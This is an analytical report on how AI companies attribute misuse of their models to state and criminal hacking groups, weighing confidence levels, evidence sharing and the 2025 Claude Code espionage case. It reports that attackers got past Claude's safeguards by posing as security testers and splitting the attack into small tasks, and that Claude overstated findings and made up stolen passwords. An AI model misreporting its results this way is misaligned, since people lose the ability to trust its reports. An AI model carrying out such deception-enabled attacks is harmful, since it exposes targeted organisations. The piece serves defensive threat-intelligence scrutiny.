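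- High confidence generally requires consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps, few assumptions and little potential for deception. Analysts must also have considered alternatives.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level.
- Low confidence means that the information is fragmented, dated, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility.

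Sophos adds that a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong.

Some of Anthropic's high-confidence attributions might not meet this definition on the published evidence alone. In GTG-84002, almost everything Anthropic described came from one user's files and conversations, which arguably count as only one source. Anthropic may have had other sources that it didn't publish. If it defined "high confidence", readers would know whether to assume so.

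None of the three companies seems to have published how often it later revised or withdrew an attribution, so readers can't tell whether "high confidence" attributions have been right 99% of the time or 75%. A company could start by privately recording a probability for each attribution when it publishes, then checking those probabilities against the cases that arrests, leaks or other companies' records later resolve.

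ODNI also requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones on the same topic. A similar rule would have helped in the Alibaba case, where Anthropic didn't explain why its count of exchanges rose sharply between June and September.

### How much certainty each action needs

How certain a company needs to be about an attribution depends on what it plans to do with it. Lin (2016) noted in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that the kind of attribution that matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to achieve.

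Let *p* be the probability that a judgement is right, *B* the benefit of acting on it if it is right, and *C* the cost of acting on it if it is wrong. The expected benefit is *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is worthwhile if the first is larger than the second:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

The table uses invented values.

| Action | What has to be true | *B* | *C* | Minimum probability |
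|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for proof of identity | The account is breaking the rules | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Ban the account | The account is breaking the rules | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Share indicators privately | The indicators belong to the operation | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Publicly name a government | The government was behind the operation | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The second column matters as much as the numbers. To justify a ban, a company only needs to show that a user broke its rules, which is often easy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allows access from China, so a student in Shanghai who uses a VPN to get help with homework breaks the same rule as an intelligence officer. An investigator could be 99% sure that an account should be banned but only 40% sure that a government was involved.

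A ban does not show that the company has proved an attribution. OpenAI banned the Korean-language accounts that it couldn't attribute. Anthropic banned the user in GTG-17001, the anti-torpedo case, for weapons work and for breaking its regional rules, but said it could not attribute the activity to a specific entity. It also banned a scientist for evading its regional restrictions. The scientist was cataloguing venom toxins, with the stated aim of developing painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic said it was not accusing any of the scientists in its biology cases of intending harm.

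The benefit of a ban is sometimes smaller than it looks. The operator of the platform that served virologists regained access within days of Anthropic's ban in May 2026. In the Malian case, the intelligence service's surveillance platform ran a local model on its own computers, so the ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance. The harm a ban can do also varies. If an account belongs to a hospital whose software depends on the model, *C* might be 50 instead of 5, which would raise the minimum probability from 33% to 83%.

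Identity checks are a less disruptive first step. Anthropic can require one when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. An innocent user loses a few minutes and some privacy. But a determined criminal can get through. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who stole AI keys, had automated the process of passing identity checks on exchanges and online marketplaces to create a stock of verified accounts.

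Sharing indicators needs more certainty because other companies may act on them without seeing the original evidence. One wrong email address could get an innocent person banned from five platforms instead of one. Careful labels reduce this risk. In GTG-54009, a commercial surveillance case, Anthropic published a list of hashtags with a warning that they were topics the user's software tracked and did not identify the user. In GTG-15001, the dating-app case, it limited the public list to infrastructure it believed the operators controlled, and gave other details to Apple and Google privately.

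Naming a government requires the most confidence because a false accusation could harm relations between countries, endanger individuals and make people less likely to believe the next accusation. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions in its biology cases because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. A company can also publish a narrower claim. If it is 95% sure that the operators are in China but only 70% sure that they work for the government, it can report the location and either leave out the sponsor or say that the sponsor is uncertain.

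Overconfidence matters much more when naming a government than when banning an account. Suppose an investigator feels 90% sure but, like the officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, is right only 58% of the time. Using the values in the table, a ban would still gain an average of 0.58 × 10 − 0.42 × 5 = 3.7, but naming a government would average 0.58 × 10 − 0.42 × 90 = −32.

The calculation also depends on whose costs and benefits count. A false accusation does much of its harm to the accused government and the people caught up in a dispute, while the company may gain publicity or support for policies it favours. If a company valued those gains at 80 and added them to *B*, its threshold for naming a government would fall from 90% to 50%. Companies may not reason this way, but the possibility is a good reason to want published evidence as well as a confidence level.

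### Appeals

A user who thinks a ban was a mistake can appeal to the company. OpenAI accepts appeals through its support team, and Anthropic has an appeal form for disabled accounts. In both cases, the company reviews its own decision.

The best way to contest a ban depends on the mistake behind it. If a hacker used a customer's stolen key, the customer could point to the sudden change in activity and network address. If investigators linked someone to a hacking group because both used the same VPN exit, that person could offer proof of identity and explain their work. But banned users may have to guess which evidence led to the ban, because a company that revealed its evidence to all of them would also reveal it to the real operators.

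An appeal is about whether the user broke the rules, so it may never address attribution. The student in Shanghai could prove they had no connection to Chinese intelligence and would still have broken the rules by using the service from an unsupported country. A user who wins an appeal gets the account back, but this doesn't automatically correct a published report or the records of other companies that have already received the account's email address as an indicator.

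## Reliance on outside threat-intelligence firms and other partners

To match an account to a known hacking group, an AI company needs records of what the group has done before. Most of these records belong to firms that investigate break-ins, filter email or run security software on victims' computers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each use these records differently, which affects who could notice a mistake.

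### Three arrangements

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups: two from China (Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon) and one each from Russia (Forest Blizzard), Iran (Crimson Sandstorm) and North Korea (Emerald Sleet). Microsoft had named the groups and supplied the initial evidence. According to its report *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Microsoft identified infrastructure that the groups used, collected activity coming from it, and passed this to OpenAI, which could then look for misuse of its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) briefly listed what each group had used its services for and referred readers to Microsoft for technical details.

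OpenAI could hardly have identified most of these groups from their prompts alone. Microsoft links Forest Blizzard to a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, but the group's users asked about satellite communication and radar imaging and for help with basic scripts, as an engineering student might. Microsoft compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to ordinary use of a search engine.

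Emerald Sleet's prompts were more distinctive. Its users looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea and drafted text that would suit phishing emails to them. Microsoft had seen the group send phishing emails to such experts in 2023. Because OpenAI saw the prompts on its own service and Microsoft tracked the emails separately, the match is some evidence that Microsoft's data had led OpenAI to the right people. If Microsoft's data had included a server that somebody else was using, OpenAI would have been much less likely to notice from the satellite questions. Neither company published the server addresses or said how confident it was that the accounts belonged to the groups.

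OpenAI has also used other firms' names for threat groups. In its June 2025 report, it used CrowdStrike's names Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda for Chinese groups, and in October 2025 it matched phishing accounts to a group Volexity calls UTA0388.

Google has both Gemini's records and those of Mandiant, its incident-response firm, so it doesn't need to ask another company. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an actor it calls UNC6418 had used Gemini to look for email addresses and sensitive account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the same actor target all of these accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Someone unconnected to the campaign would be very unlikely to research the same accounts just before it, so this strongly links the Gemini use to the attack. OpenAI or Anthropic would have needed a partner to see that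 link. However, it doesn't show who the hackers worked for, and Google left UNC6418 unattributed.

The evidence about Temp.HEX, a group based in China, is weaker. The group used Gemini and other AI tools to research individuals, including some in Pakistan, and later attacked similar targets there, but Google did not see it attack the individuals it had researched.

Google expresses different degrees of certainty when it links activity to groups. In February it named APT31 and APT42 outright but called other activity only "likely associated" with APT41. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group named APT45 outright and said that a cluster called UNC5673 had "notable overlaps" with TEMP.Hex, without merging the two. Google can also attribute a cluster to a government before deciding which established group, if any, the cluster belongs to. For example, it calls UNC2970 a North Korean government-backed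 actor, although the UNC prefix means the cluster is still uncategorised.

The disadvantage of Google's arrangement is that one company does the whole comparison. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that the Iranian group TEMP.Zagros had given Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key. Investigators could have searched Mandiant's records for that address, though Google did not say whether they did. If Mandiant had assigned the server to the wrong group, Google would have repeated the mistake in its Gemini attribution, and no outsider could have caught it.

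Anthropic gives groups its own GTG numbers and then compares the groups with what other organisations have published. Its groupings therefore depend less on other firms' decisions. If Microsoft split one of its groups in two, Anthropic would only have to revise the comparison. But a GTG number alone doesn't connect an account to a known group or a government, so readers have to rely on the comparison for that.

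### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

Anthropic called its attribution of GTG-20006 consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, as described earlier, but did not list that reporting. The one outside account of these attacks that it mentions is Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), which describes hackers who tampered with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues to steal logins and install malware. Microsoft calls these hackers Storm-2945 and considers them a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard. ("Storm" and a number is its label for a new or developing cluster.)

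The first step is to establish that GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 are the same people.

| Feature | Microsoft on Storm-2945 | Anthropic on GTG-20006 |
|---|---|---|
| Guest Wi-Fi | Redirected guests' traffic from early May 2026; Microsoft was still investigating how the hackers got in | Redirected guests' traffic after using stolen administrator logins at three or more companies that run hotel Wi-Fi |
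| Microsoft 365 accounts | Tricked people into approving the hackers' login on a real Microsoft page | Used the same trick as its main way in |
| Malware | Installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service", posing as a system update | Included a program called "CloudSyncSvc"; fake updates delivered some of the malware |
| Antivirus | Stopped Microsoft Defender from updating its list of known malware | Froze security updates on victims' computers |
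| Use of AI | Supported a significant part of the operations | Present at every stage |

GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 are very probably the same operation, or at least parts of one. Two unrelated teams are unlikely to have attacked hotel Wi-Fi with this combination of methods in the same few months, and Anthropic says that Microsoft's report covers the method used in its case. The name "Cloud Sync Service" and the fake updates are weaker evidence on their own, because other hackers might also choose such a deliberately dull name and fake updates are common.

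The next step, linking Storm-2945 to Midnight Blizzard, depends on Microsoft's analysis. Microsoft cited technical similarities to Storm-2372, a cluster that it also considers part of Midnight Blizzard and that used the same login trick throughout 2025. It also cited how the hackers copied email out of Microsoft 365, their use of messaging apps to approach victims, and their choice of victims. Microsoft is unusually well placed to judge the technical similarities and the email copying because the attacks happened on its own service. But other hackers also use the login trick, and Microsoft did not say how it had ruled them out or give a confidence level.

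Forest Blizzard, the GRU group, was another Russian candidate. Microsoft acknowledged that CaptiveCrunch had some similarities to a Forest Blizzard operation it had exposed in April 2026, which also redirected people's internet traffic. Microsoft nevertheless attributed CaptiveCrunch to Storm-2945, without explaining in detail why it gave these similarities less weight.

The American and British governments made the final link, from Midnight Blizzard to the SVR. Anthropic did not investigate it, and probably could not have done so from Claude accounts.

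Microsoft had cited an assessment by the security firm ReliaQuest that the hackers wanted the accounts of corporate travellers, which by itself would fit criminals almost as well as spies. Anthropic added a good deal of evidence about the operators and their aims. It identified a Russian-speaking operator and found that the hackers were particularly interested in hotel guests connected to Ukraine. They also scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a drone's vision system. Anthropic could see these plans and priorities because the operators ran much of the campaign through Claude.

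Some of the hackers' activity fits poorly with Midnight Blizzard, which mainly targets the United States and Europe. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies. Criminals could also have a motive for this theft, since identity records can be sold. More importantly, the interest in Ukrainian soldiers and drones is good evidence that the Russian state was involved but poor evidence that it was the SVR in particular, since the GRU would want the same information.

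The attribution to Russia is therefore more certain than the attribution to Midnight Blizzard. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 95% chance that GTG-20006 is Storm-2945 and an 80% chance that Storm-2945 belongs to Midnight Blizzard. The chance that both are true is 76%. But if Storm-2945 does not belong to Midnight Blizzard, it may well belong to another Russian agency. If the chance of that is 75%, the probability that GTG-20006 is a Russian state group is at least 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75), or about 90%.

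Microsoft's and Anthropic's findings also may not be independent. Microsoft published its report on 31 July 2026 and thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, and Anthropic's report followed in September. Anthropic might have given Microsoft evidence in the spring, then found in the autumn that its view was consistent with a report it had helped to produce. This probably did not happen with the group's identity, because Microsoft's stated reasons for the link to Midnight Blizzard are mostly things it could see for itself, but it could easily have happened with the hackers' use of AI. Neither company has said what it gave the other.

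### Tips between organisations

Tips, unlike published reports, determine where investigators look. A good tip narrows the search to a few accounts, which raises the starting odds that each is linked to the group, but investigators should not count the tip again as confirmation of what they find.

Anthropic credited INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner both with prompting its review of GTG-04001, the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and with independently confirming who was involved. All Eyes on Wagner had also reported that in 2017 the Wagner Group created and funded Radio Lengo Songo, the radio station at the centre of the case. If the two organisations named suspects in their tip, their later agreement with Anthropic would partly reflect that starting point. Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

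The contents of the account are better independent evidence, because they existed whether or not a tip led investigators to them. The user had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", scored the station's staff on their articles, and prepared statements for the director of the local Russian House, a cultural centre.

In the Kenyan case (GTG-54004), OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a repeat offender, which suggests that the person was using both companies' models, perhaps because OpenAI had already banned that person. The tip helped Anthropic find the account but not identify who had ordered the work.

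OpenAI and Anthropic have also missed connections until one of them published a report, as with the operation OpenAI calls "A2Z". Sharing information privately could have revealed that match sooner and probably made it more reliable, since companies usually leave users' email addresses and payment details out of public reports.

Some operators spread their work over several models, which makes sharing information more valuable. In February 2025, OpenAI described actors, apparently from China, who had used or tried to use both its models and those of another American lab. The actors were connected to a surveillance operation and to anti-American articles in Spanish. UNC5673, the cluster that overlaps with TEMP.Hex, uses software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. If such software divided an operator's requests equally, each company would see about a third of them, and a prompt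 that named the operator's employer might reach only a company that had no other reason to investigate.

Microsoft promised in 2024 to tell other AI providers when it found that a group it tracks was using their services, and to share data so that they could verify its findings. Verification is important because a provider that bans every account on a partner's list without looking for its own evidence only repeats the partner's judgement.

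### Circular reporting

Several reports can seem to confirm an attribution when they all rely on the same evidence. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. It is especially easy to miss when each report comes from a different organisation.

Suppose there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a particular hacking group is behind an account. Three security firms then name that group, and each is five times as likely to do so if the group is responsible as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 5). If the firms investigated independently, the odds become 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 9, a probability of 93%.

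Suppose the second and third firms only repeated the first firm's finding. They would have named the group whether or not the first firm was right, so their reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds are then 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. With the same three headlines, the attribution can therefore be nearly certain or more likely wrong than right.

Most cases probably fall in between. A firm might have some evidence of its own but interpret it after reading that a competitor blames a famous group. If the firm agrees 90% of the time when the competitor is right and 60% of the time when the competitor is wrong, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

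| Second and third reports | Their likelihood ratios | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both independent | 5 and 5 | 125 to 9 | 93% |
| One independent, one copied | 5 and 1 | 25 to 9 | 74% |
| Both influenced by the first | 1.5 and 1.5 | 11.25 to 9 | 56% |
| Both copied | 1 and 1 | 5 to 9 | 36% |

The February 2024 disclosure is an example of one investigation producing several publications. OpenAI and Microsoft each published an account, and Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* (2024) announced the same five groups on the same day. In a March 2026 post, Microsoft again described how Emerald Sleet had used language models to research known software flaws, and gave the same flaw as an example. Someone who counted publications could therefore find four sources for a finding that depended on one company's identification of the groups' servers, though none of this was misleading, because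 Microsoft mentioned that it had worked with OpenAI.

News outlets and official bodies can also repeat these attributions. iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch* credits the attribution to Microsoft, but its headline states the link as a fact. Official documents can be harder to interpret, because readers may assume that a government has secret evidence. But CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief 26-08* (2026), which the EU institutions' cybersecurity service wrote for political leaders and senior managers, analysed 363 reports and relied "exclusively on open sources". Repeating a firm's attribution in a brief like this does not strengthen the firm's evidence.

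The best way to test whether organisations' findings are independent is to ask what each could see for itself. Anthropic's account of how the hackers got into hotel Wi-Fi can't have come from Microsoft's report, because Microsoft hadn't yet worked this out. The link to Midnight Blizzard has no comparable second source, though Anthropic's judgement that the hackers' methods and targets resembled Russian state espionage partly supports it.

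The order of the steps also matters, because an outside report can't independently confirm an attribution that was based on it. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf (GTG-54009). It attributed the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, or to someone acting for it. Anthropic said its findings independently corroborated a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which had found an S2T brochure describing very similar capabilities in leaked Colombian military files. The match with the brochure is real confirmation if the user's own files named S2T, but not if investigators recognised S2T because they had read about the brochure. Anthropic did not explain how it identified the company.

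### Group boundaries and name mapping

Firms can also seem to disagree when they have only defined their threat groups differently. Because of these differences, matching one firm's group names to another's is not always straightforward, according to Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025).

In June 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced that its analysts and Microsoft's had matched their names for more than 80 groups. They agreed, for example, that Microsoft's Secret Blizzard and CrowdStrike's Venomous Bear are the same Russian group. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* said that Google's Mandiant and Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, would also contribute. The firms did not try to agree on a single set of names.

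Others had made such tables before, including the security firm Secureworks, which started one in 2020. According to CrowdStrike, in most earlier attempts researchers read public reports and judged whether one company's group was the same as another's. Readers of these tables could mistake a guess for a fact. If a blogger wrongly listed two groups as the same, an AI company might match an account to the first group and then describe it using information about the second. Analysts who can compare unpublished evidence should make fewer of these mistakes.

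The joint table covers only some groups. Microsoft said in 2024 that it tracked more than 300, so 80 would be roughly a quarter of them, although the figures come from different years. The announcement also describes its matches in different ways. It identifies Secret Blizzard and Venomous Bear as the same adversary, but describes Volt Typhoon and Vanguard Panda only as groups that the firms had confirmed to be Chinese state-sponsored. Agreement about the country does not establish that the firms are tracking the same people.

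A table of groups also doesn't show where a new cluster belongs. Microsoft and CrowdStrike agree that Midnight Blizzard corresponds to Cozy Bear, but Microsoft placed Storm-2945 in Midnight Blizzard from its own evidence a year after the firms published their table. CrowdStrike may not have made the same judgement, so a reader who translated Anthropic's "Midnight Blizzard" into "Cozy Bear" could be wrongly attributing it to CrowdStrike.

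### What firms choose to report

Security firms make money from what they know about attackers, and this influences what AI companies can learn from them. Microsoft ended its account of CaptiveCrunch with a long list of its own products that detect the malware, and told customers that the latest information about the hackers was in reports that require a licence. In its announcement about names, CrowdStrike called itself the leader in the field and offered a free trial.

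This doesn't make the attributions wrong, since firms also have good reason to be accurate. Customers who prepare for the wrong attackers may suffer for it, and competitors are quick to point out mistakes. Microsoft also published four domains, six IP addresses and two file fingerprints from CaptiveCrunch, all of which anyone can look up. The incentives probably have more effect on which attacks firms investigate. A firm sees the networks of customers who can afford its products, so a bank is more likely to appear in its records than a group of exiled activists. A link to a famous group also attracts more attention than a new numbered cluster, which may encourage firms to merge clusters too early.

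AI companies make their own choices about which countries to cover. OpenAI's June 2026 report, which was about China, described part of the company's mission as stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" from misusing AI. OpenAI's August report was about Russia, and its October report covered Russia and Iran. The February 2024 disclosure named groups from those three countries and North Korea. Google Threat Intelligence Group concentrated on the same four in February 2026, though it also mentioned propaganda from Saudi Arabia. Anthropic's September report covered more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Mali.

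None of the three companies' 2026 reports appears to name the American, British or Israeli government as the sponsor of an operation. These governments may still use AI for hacking or propaganda, through their own models or under contracts that keep their requests out of the developer's records. Anyone in Iran or mainland China breaks a regional rule just by logging in, unlike these governments' staff, so ordinary enforcement will uncover more Iranian and Chinese accounts. Western firms may also be reluctant to expose governments that are their customers or regulators. Part of the imbalance may also be real, because these governments might run fewer covert campaigns through commercial chatbots. Public reports can't show how much each explanation contributes.

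The imbalance can affect individual attributions if investigators estimate their starting odds from published cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that countries A and B run equally many operations, but security firms expose 80% of A's and only 20% of B's. An investigator who relied on published cases would start with odds of 4 to 1 that a new operation came from A, when the true odds are even. A clue that is twice as probable if B is responsible should then make B the more likely source by 2 to 1, but this investigator would still favour A by 2 to 1.

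## The 2025 Claude Code espionage case and the dispute over public evidence

Anthropic published very little evidence for its best-known attribution. On 13 November 2025, the company announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Nearly all of the 13-page full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how the attack worked.

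The hackers built a framework that split each attack into small tasks for Claude, which mostly used ordinary open-source security tools. They told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and banned accounts over the next ten days.

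### The evidence for "Chinese" and "state-sponsored"

Anthropic did not explain in the report why it thought the group was Chinese. The report has no section on attribution and no IP addresses, domains or file fingerprints. It doesn't name the victims, their countries or the hackers' tools, or give the number of accounts. The phrase "high confidence" comes from a separate Anthropic blog post with the same title.

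The company gave its reasons later. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, described some of them in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Logan Graham, who leads an Anthropic team that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave a similar list to two congressional subcommittees on 17 December. His testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

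| Evidence | Source | Does it suggest China? | Does it suggest a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-resourced, professionally coordinated operation | November report | No | Weakly |
| Claude sorted stolen data by intelligence value, and the hackers seem to have passed access to other teams | November report | No | Somewhat, though criminals also sort data and sell access |
| Infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups | Klein; Graham also cited infrastructure | Potentially strongly | Potentially strongly |
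| Targets that matched Chinese intelligence priorities | Klein and Graham | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Office hours, with lunch breaks and free weekends | Klein and Graham | Weakly | Weakly |
| No activity on a Chinese holiday | Klein and Graham | Somewhat | Hardly |

The infrastructure is probably the best evidence. Graham said the hackers hid their location behind a private network they controlled. If an earlier attack that investigators traced to a Chinese agency had used a server in that network, the link could be very strong. But several groups can share such a network, and Anthropic didn't name the earlier groups or describe the overlap.

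Klein said the targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security, but this is hard to assess without knowing who they were. Russian or North Korean hackers might also want to break into technology companies and government agencies.

The operators' working hours fit mainland China, but also everywhere else in the same time zone. Investigators would have had to separate those hours from Claude's, since Claude could work for one to six hours between approvals that took a person 2 to 20 minutes. Anthropic estimated four to six critical human decisions per hacking campaign. If each target counts as one campaign, 30 targets would produce at most 120 to 180 such decisions, enough for only a rough chart of working hours.

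The holiday evidence is puzzling because mainland China had no public holiday between early June and 1 October 2025. According to Graham, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, so most or all of the attacks should have happened in September. The hackers may have taken an earlier holiday while they were still building their framework. They may also have been inactive at the start of October, but by then Anthropic's bans could have been the reason. Klein mentioned one holiday and Graham spoke of "holidays", but neither said which.

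Neither of them mentioned the language of the prompts, which was a clue in several of Anthropic's later Chinese cases. They also didn't report an order, a contract or an employer. Graham said at different points that the group was "sponsored" or "backed" by the Chinese Communist Party, or "affiliated" with it, and these terms could describe quite different relationships. Without the undisclosed overlap with earlier groups, the published clues would fit a private Chinese hacking company about as well as a government unit.

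### Doubts about the culprit and doubts about the AI

The main complaint in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) was the missing indicators. British security researcher Kevin Beaumont argued that their complete absence strongly suggested Anthropic did not want others to challenge its claims. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information but got no answer.

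The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant known as Kostas T, who complained that Anthropic had given defenders neither an indicator nor an "attribution hint". Another specialist, djnn, said that threat reports normally include domains, file fingerprints, the addresses and dates of phishing emails, and the names of the attackers' tools. The Stack noted that Volexity had published indicators in its October report on UTA0388, one of the groups in OpenAI's phishing case.

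Beaumont and djnn wanted indicators largely so that defenders could find similar attacks on their own networks. Indicators also let outsiders test an attribution, although they would not have shown on their own that the hackers were Chinese. Because Volexity and Proofpoint both published indicators, anyone can see that the groups they tracked shared a domain and several IP addresses. Nobody outside Anthropic and its private contacts can make that comparison for GTG-1002.

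Few of these critics argued that someone other than China was responsible. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, came closest when she told CyberScoop that some of the behaviour didn't fit a Chinese group interested purely in espionage. She thought such a group would build its own system instead of using an American model whose owner was likely to catch it. She suggested the hackers wanted attention, perhaps to send Washington a message. The Grugq, a well-known researcher, asked why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic at all if China was doing so well in AI.

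This objection looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have since described many users in China, including some they linked to the police, who chose American models despite having Chinese ones. OpenAI said it could not determine why two Chinese operations had used American AI to criticise American technology policy. The simplest explanation is that the American models were better, which is also the explanation Graham gave Congress for GTG-1002.

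Many of the other criticisms concerned how much Claude had done. The researcher Daniel Card dismissed the report as "marketing guff". In an Ars Technica article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Beaumont said the hackers had not invented anything new. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* pointed out that only a few of the dozens of attempted break-ins had succeeded. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had intervened.

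Anthropic conceded some of this. It reported that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes made up stolen passwords. Klein said people had built the framework, which was the hardest part. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its blog post, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, often several per second. This was a large error, but it is irrelevant to who the hackers were.

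The dispute over who ran the operation is mostly independent of the dispute over how much of the work Claude did, since either Chinese spies or criminals could have used Claude for a small or large share of it. The two are connected because the operation's scale was cited as a sign of state backing. Graham estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. If he is right, the scale is weaker evidence of state backing. Anthropic made the same point in its report, warning that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now potentially carry out attacks like this one.

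### China's reply and the missing confirmation

A Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the accusation on 14 November. Spokesperson Lin Jian said that he was not familiar with the specifics, called the accusation groundless and without evidence, and added that China opposes hacking (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). Someone unfamiliar with the specifics can't know whether there is evidence, so the denial is not very informative. But Anthropic had published so little evidence that the accusation was easy to deny.

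Anthropic told its critics that other organisations had the evidence. Klein said the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. He also said he could not disclose some of the evidence. Graham said that the recipients included other leading AI developers, and that Anthropic had notified victims and worked with the authorities.

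So at least some outsiders could have checked part of the attribution. Neither they nor any victim or government appears to have publicly confirmed or disputed it. This silence is only weak evidence against Anthropic's attribution, because companies rarely volunteer that spies have broken into their networks, and governments often keep such findings secret.

Members of Congress repeated the attribution, apparently relying on Anthropic for it. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited Anthropic's report for the facts when it invited the company to testify. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said that the Chinese government had launched the attack, and the chairman, Andy Ogles, called it an intentional attempt to undermine the United States. Neither cited another source. Google's witness, Royal Hansen, referred more carefully to "the attack described by Anthropic". When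 another member asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see of such incidents, Graham said he was not familiar with that.

Some details became less accurate in later accounts. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but they had only tried to breach that many. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee's article for the security training organisation SANS, described about 30 "US targets", whereas Graham's written testimony had described the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

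### What changed in 2026

Anthropic published much more evidence in its September 2026 report. The cases with lists of indicators include the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 and four groups of criminals or activists. For some of them, Anthropic gave the network addresses that the attackers connected from, along with domains or Telegram group numbers. But it published no such list for the Changsha hackers, GTG-10007, and did not add one for the 2025 case.

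Anthropic also changed how it referred to that case. It now calls the group GTG-10002, matching its newer five-digit numbers, and described the November 2025 case as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This sounds weaker than "high confidence", but Anthropic did not announce a downgrade or mention any new doubts. In written answers to Congress after the December hearing, Graham still called the campaign "CCP-backed". The September report also uses "suspected state-sponsored groups" as a general category, so the new wording may only reflect a more cautious house style. Anthropic could have settled the question by stating its current confidence.

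### What a company could safely publish

A company can have good reasons to withhold some evidence. Prompts may contain victims' passwords or instructions that would help other hackers. Naming a victim can damage its reputation and attract more attacks. Operators can also learn from a report how the company caught them. At the hearing, Ogles worried that the hackers were watching to see how Anthropic had detected them so that they could do better next time.

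These reasons apply much more to some evidence than to others.

| Evidence | What outsiders could do with it | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of human activity by hour and date | Check the time zone, lunch breaks and holiday | Low, since Anthropic has already described the pattern |
| Server addresses, with dates of use | Search their own records for the same servers | Moderate, since some may be hijacked devices or have new users |
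| Number of targets by country and industry | Compare China with other possible culprits | Low to moderate, since a small category may identify a victim |
| Names of tools and samples of code | Look for matches with known groups | Moderate to high, depending on the code |
| Full prompts | Examine the language and instructions | High |
| Names of victims | Ask them what they found | High, unless they agree |

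Publishing the chart of working hours seems the easiest to justify. After Graham told Congress about the hackers' lunch breaks, the hackers knew that Anthropic had noticed the breaks, so the chart would have revealed little more.

Whether to publish server addresses is a harder question. After the bans, the hackers knew that Anthropic had found some of their accounts, but they may not have known which servers it had recognised. Secrecy might have helped investigators watch those servers for a while. This reason weakens with time, so a company that can't safely publish addresses at once could do so six months later. In the meantime, sharing them privately protects the organisations that receive them, but it leaves out small companies, universities and independent researchers, who might recognise something that Anthropic's partners had missed.

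Outside review could help where publication is too risky. Anthropic could let investigators from a security firm read the case file and then publish answers to a few questions:

- Do the firm's own records show a Chinese group using these servers before September 2025?
- Which holiday did the hackers observe, and had Anthropic already started banning their accounts?
- Which other culprits did Anthropic consider, and what ruled them out?

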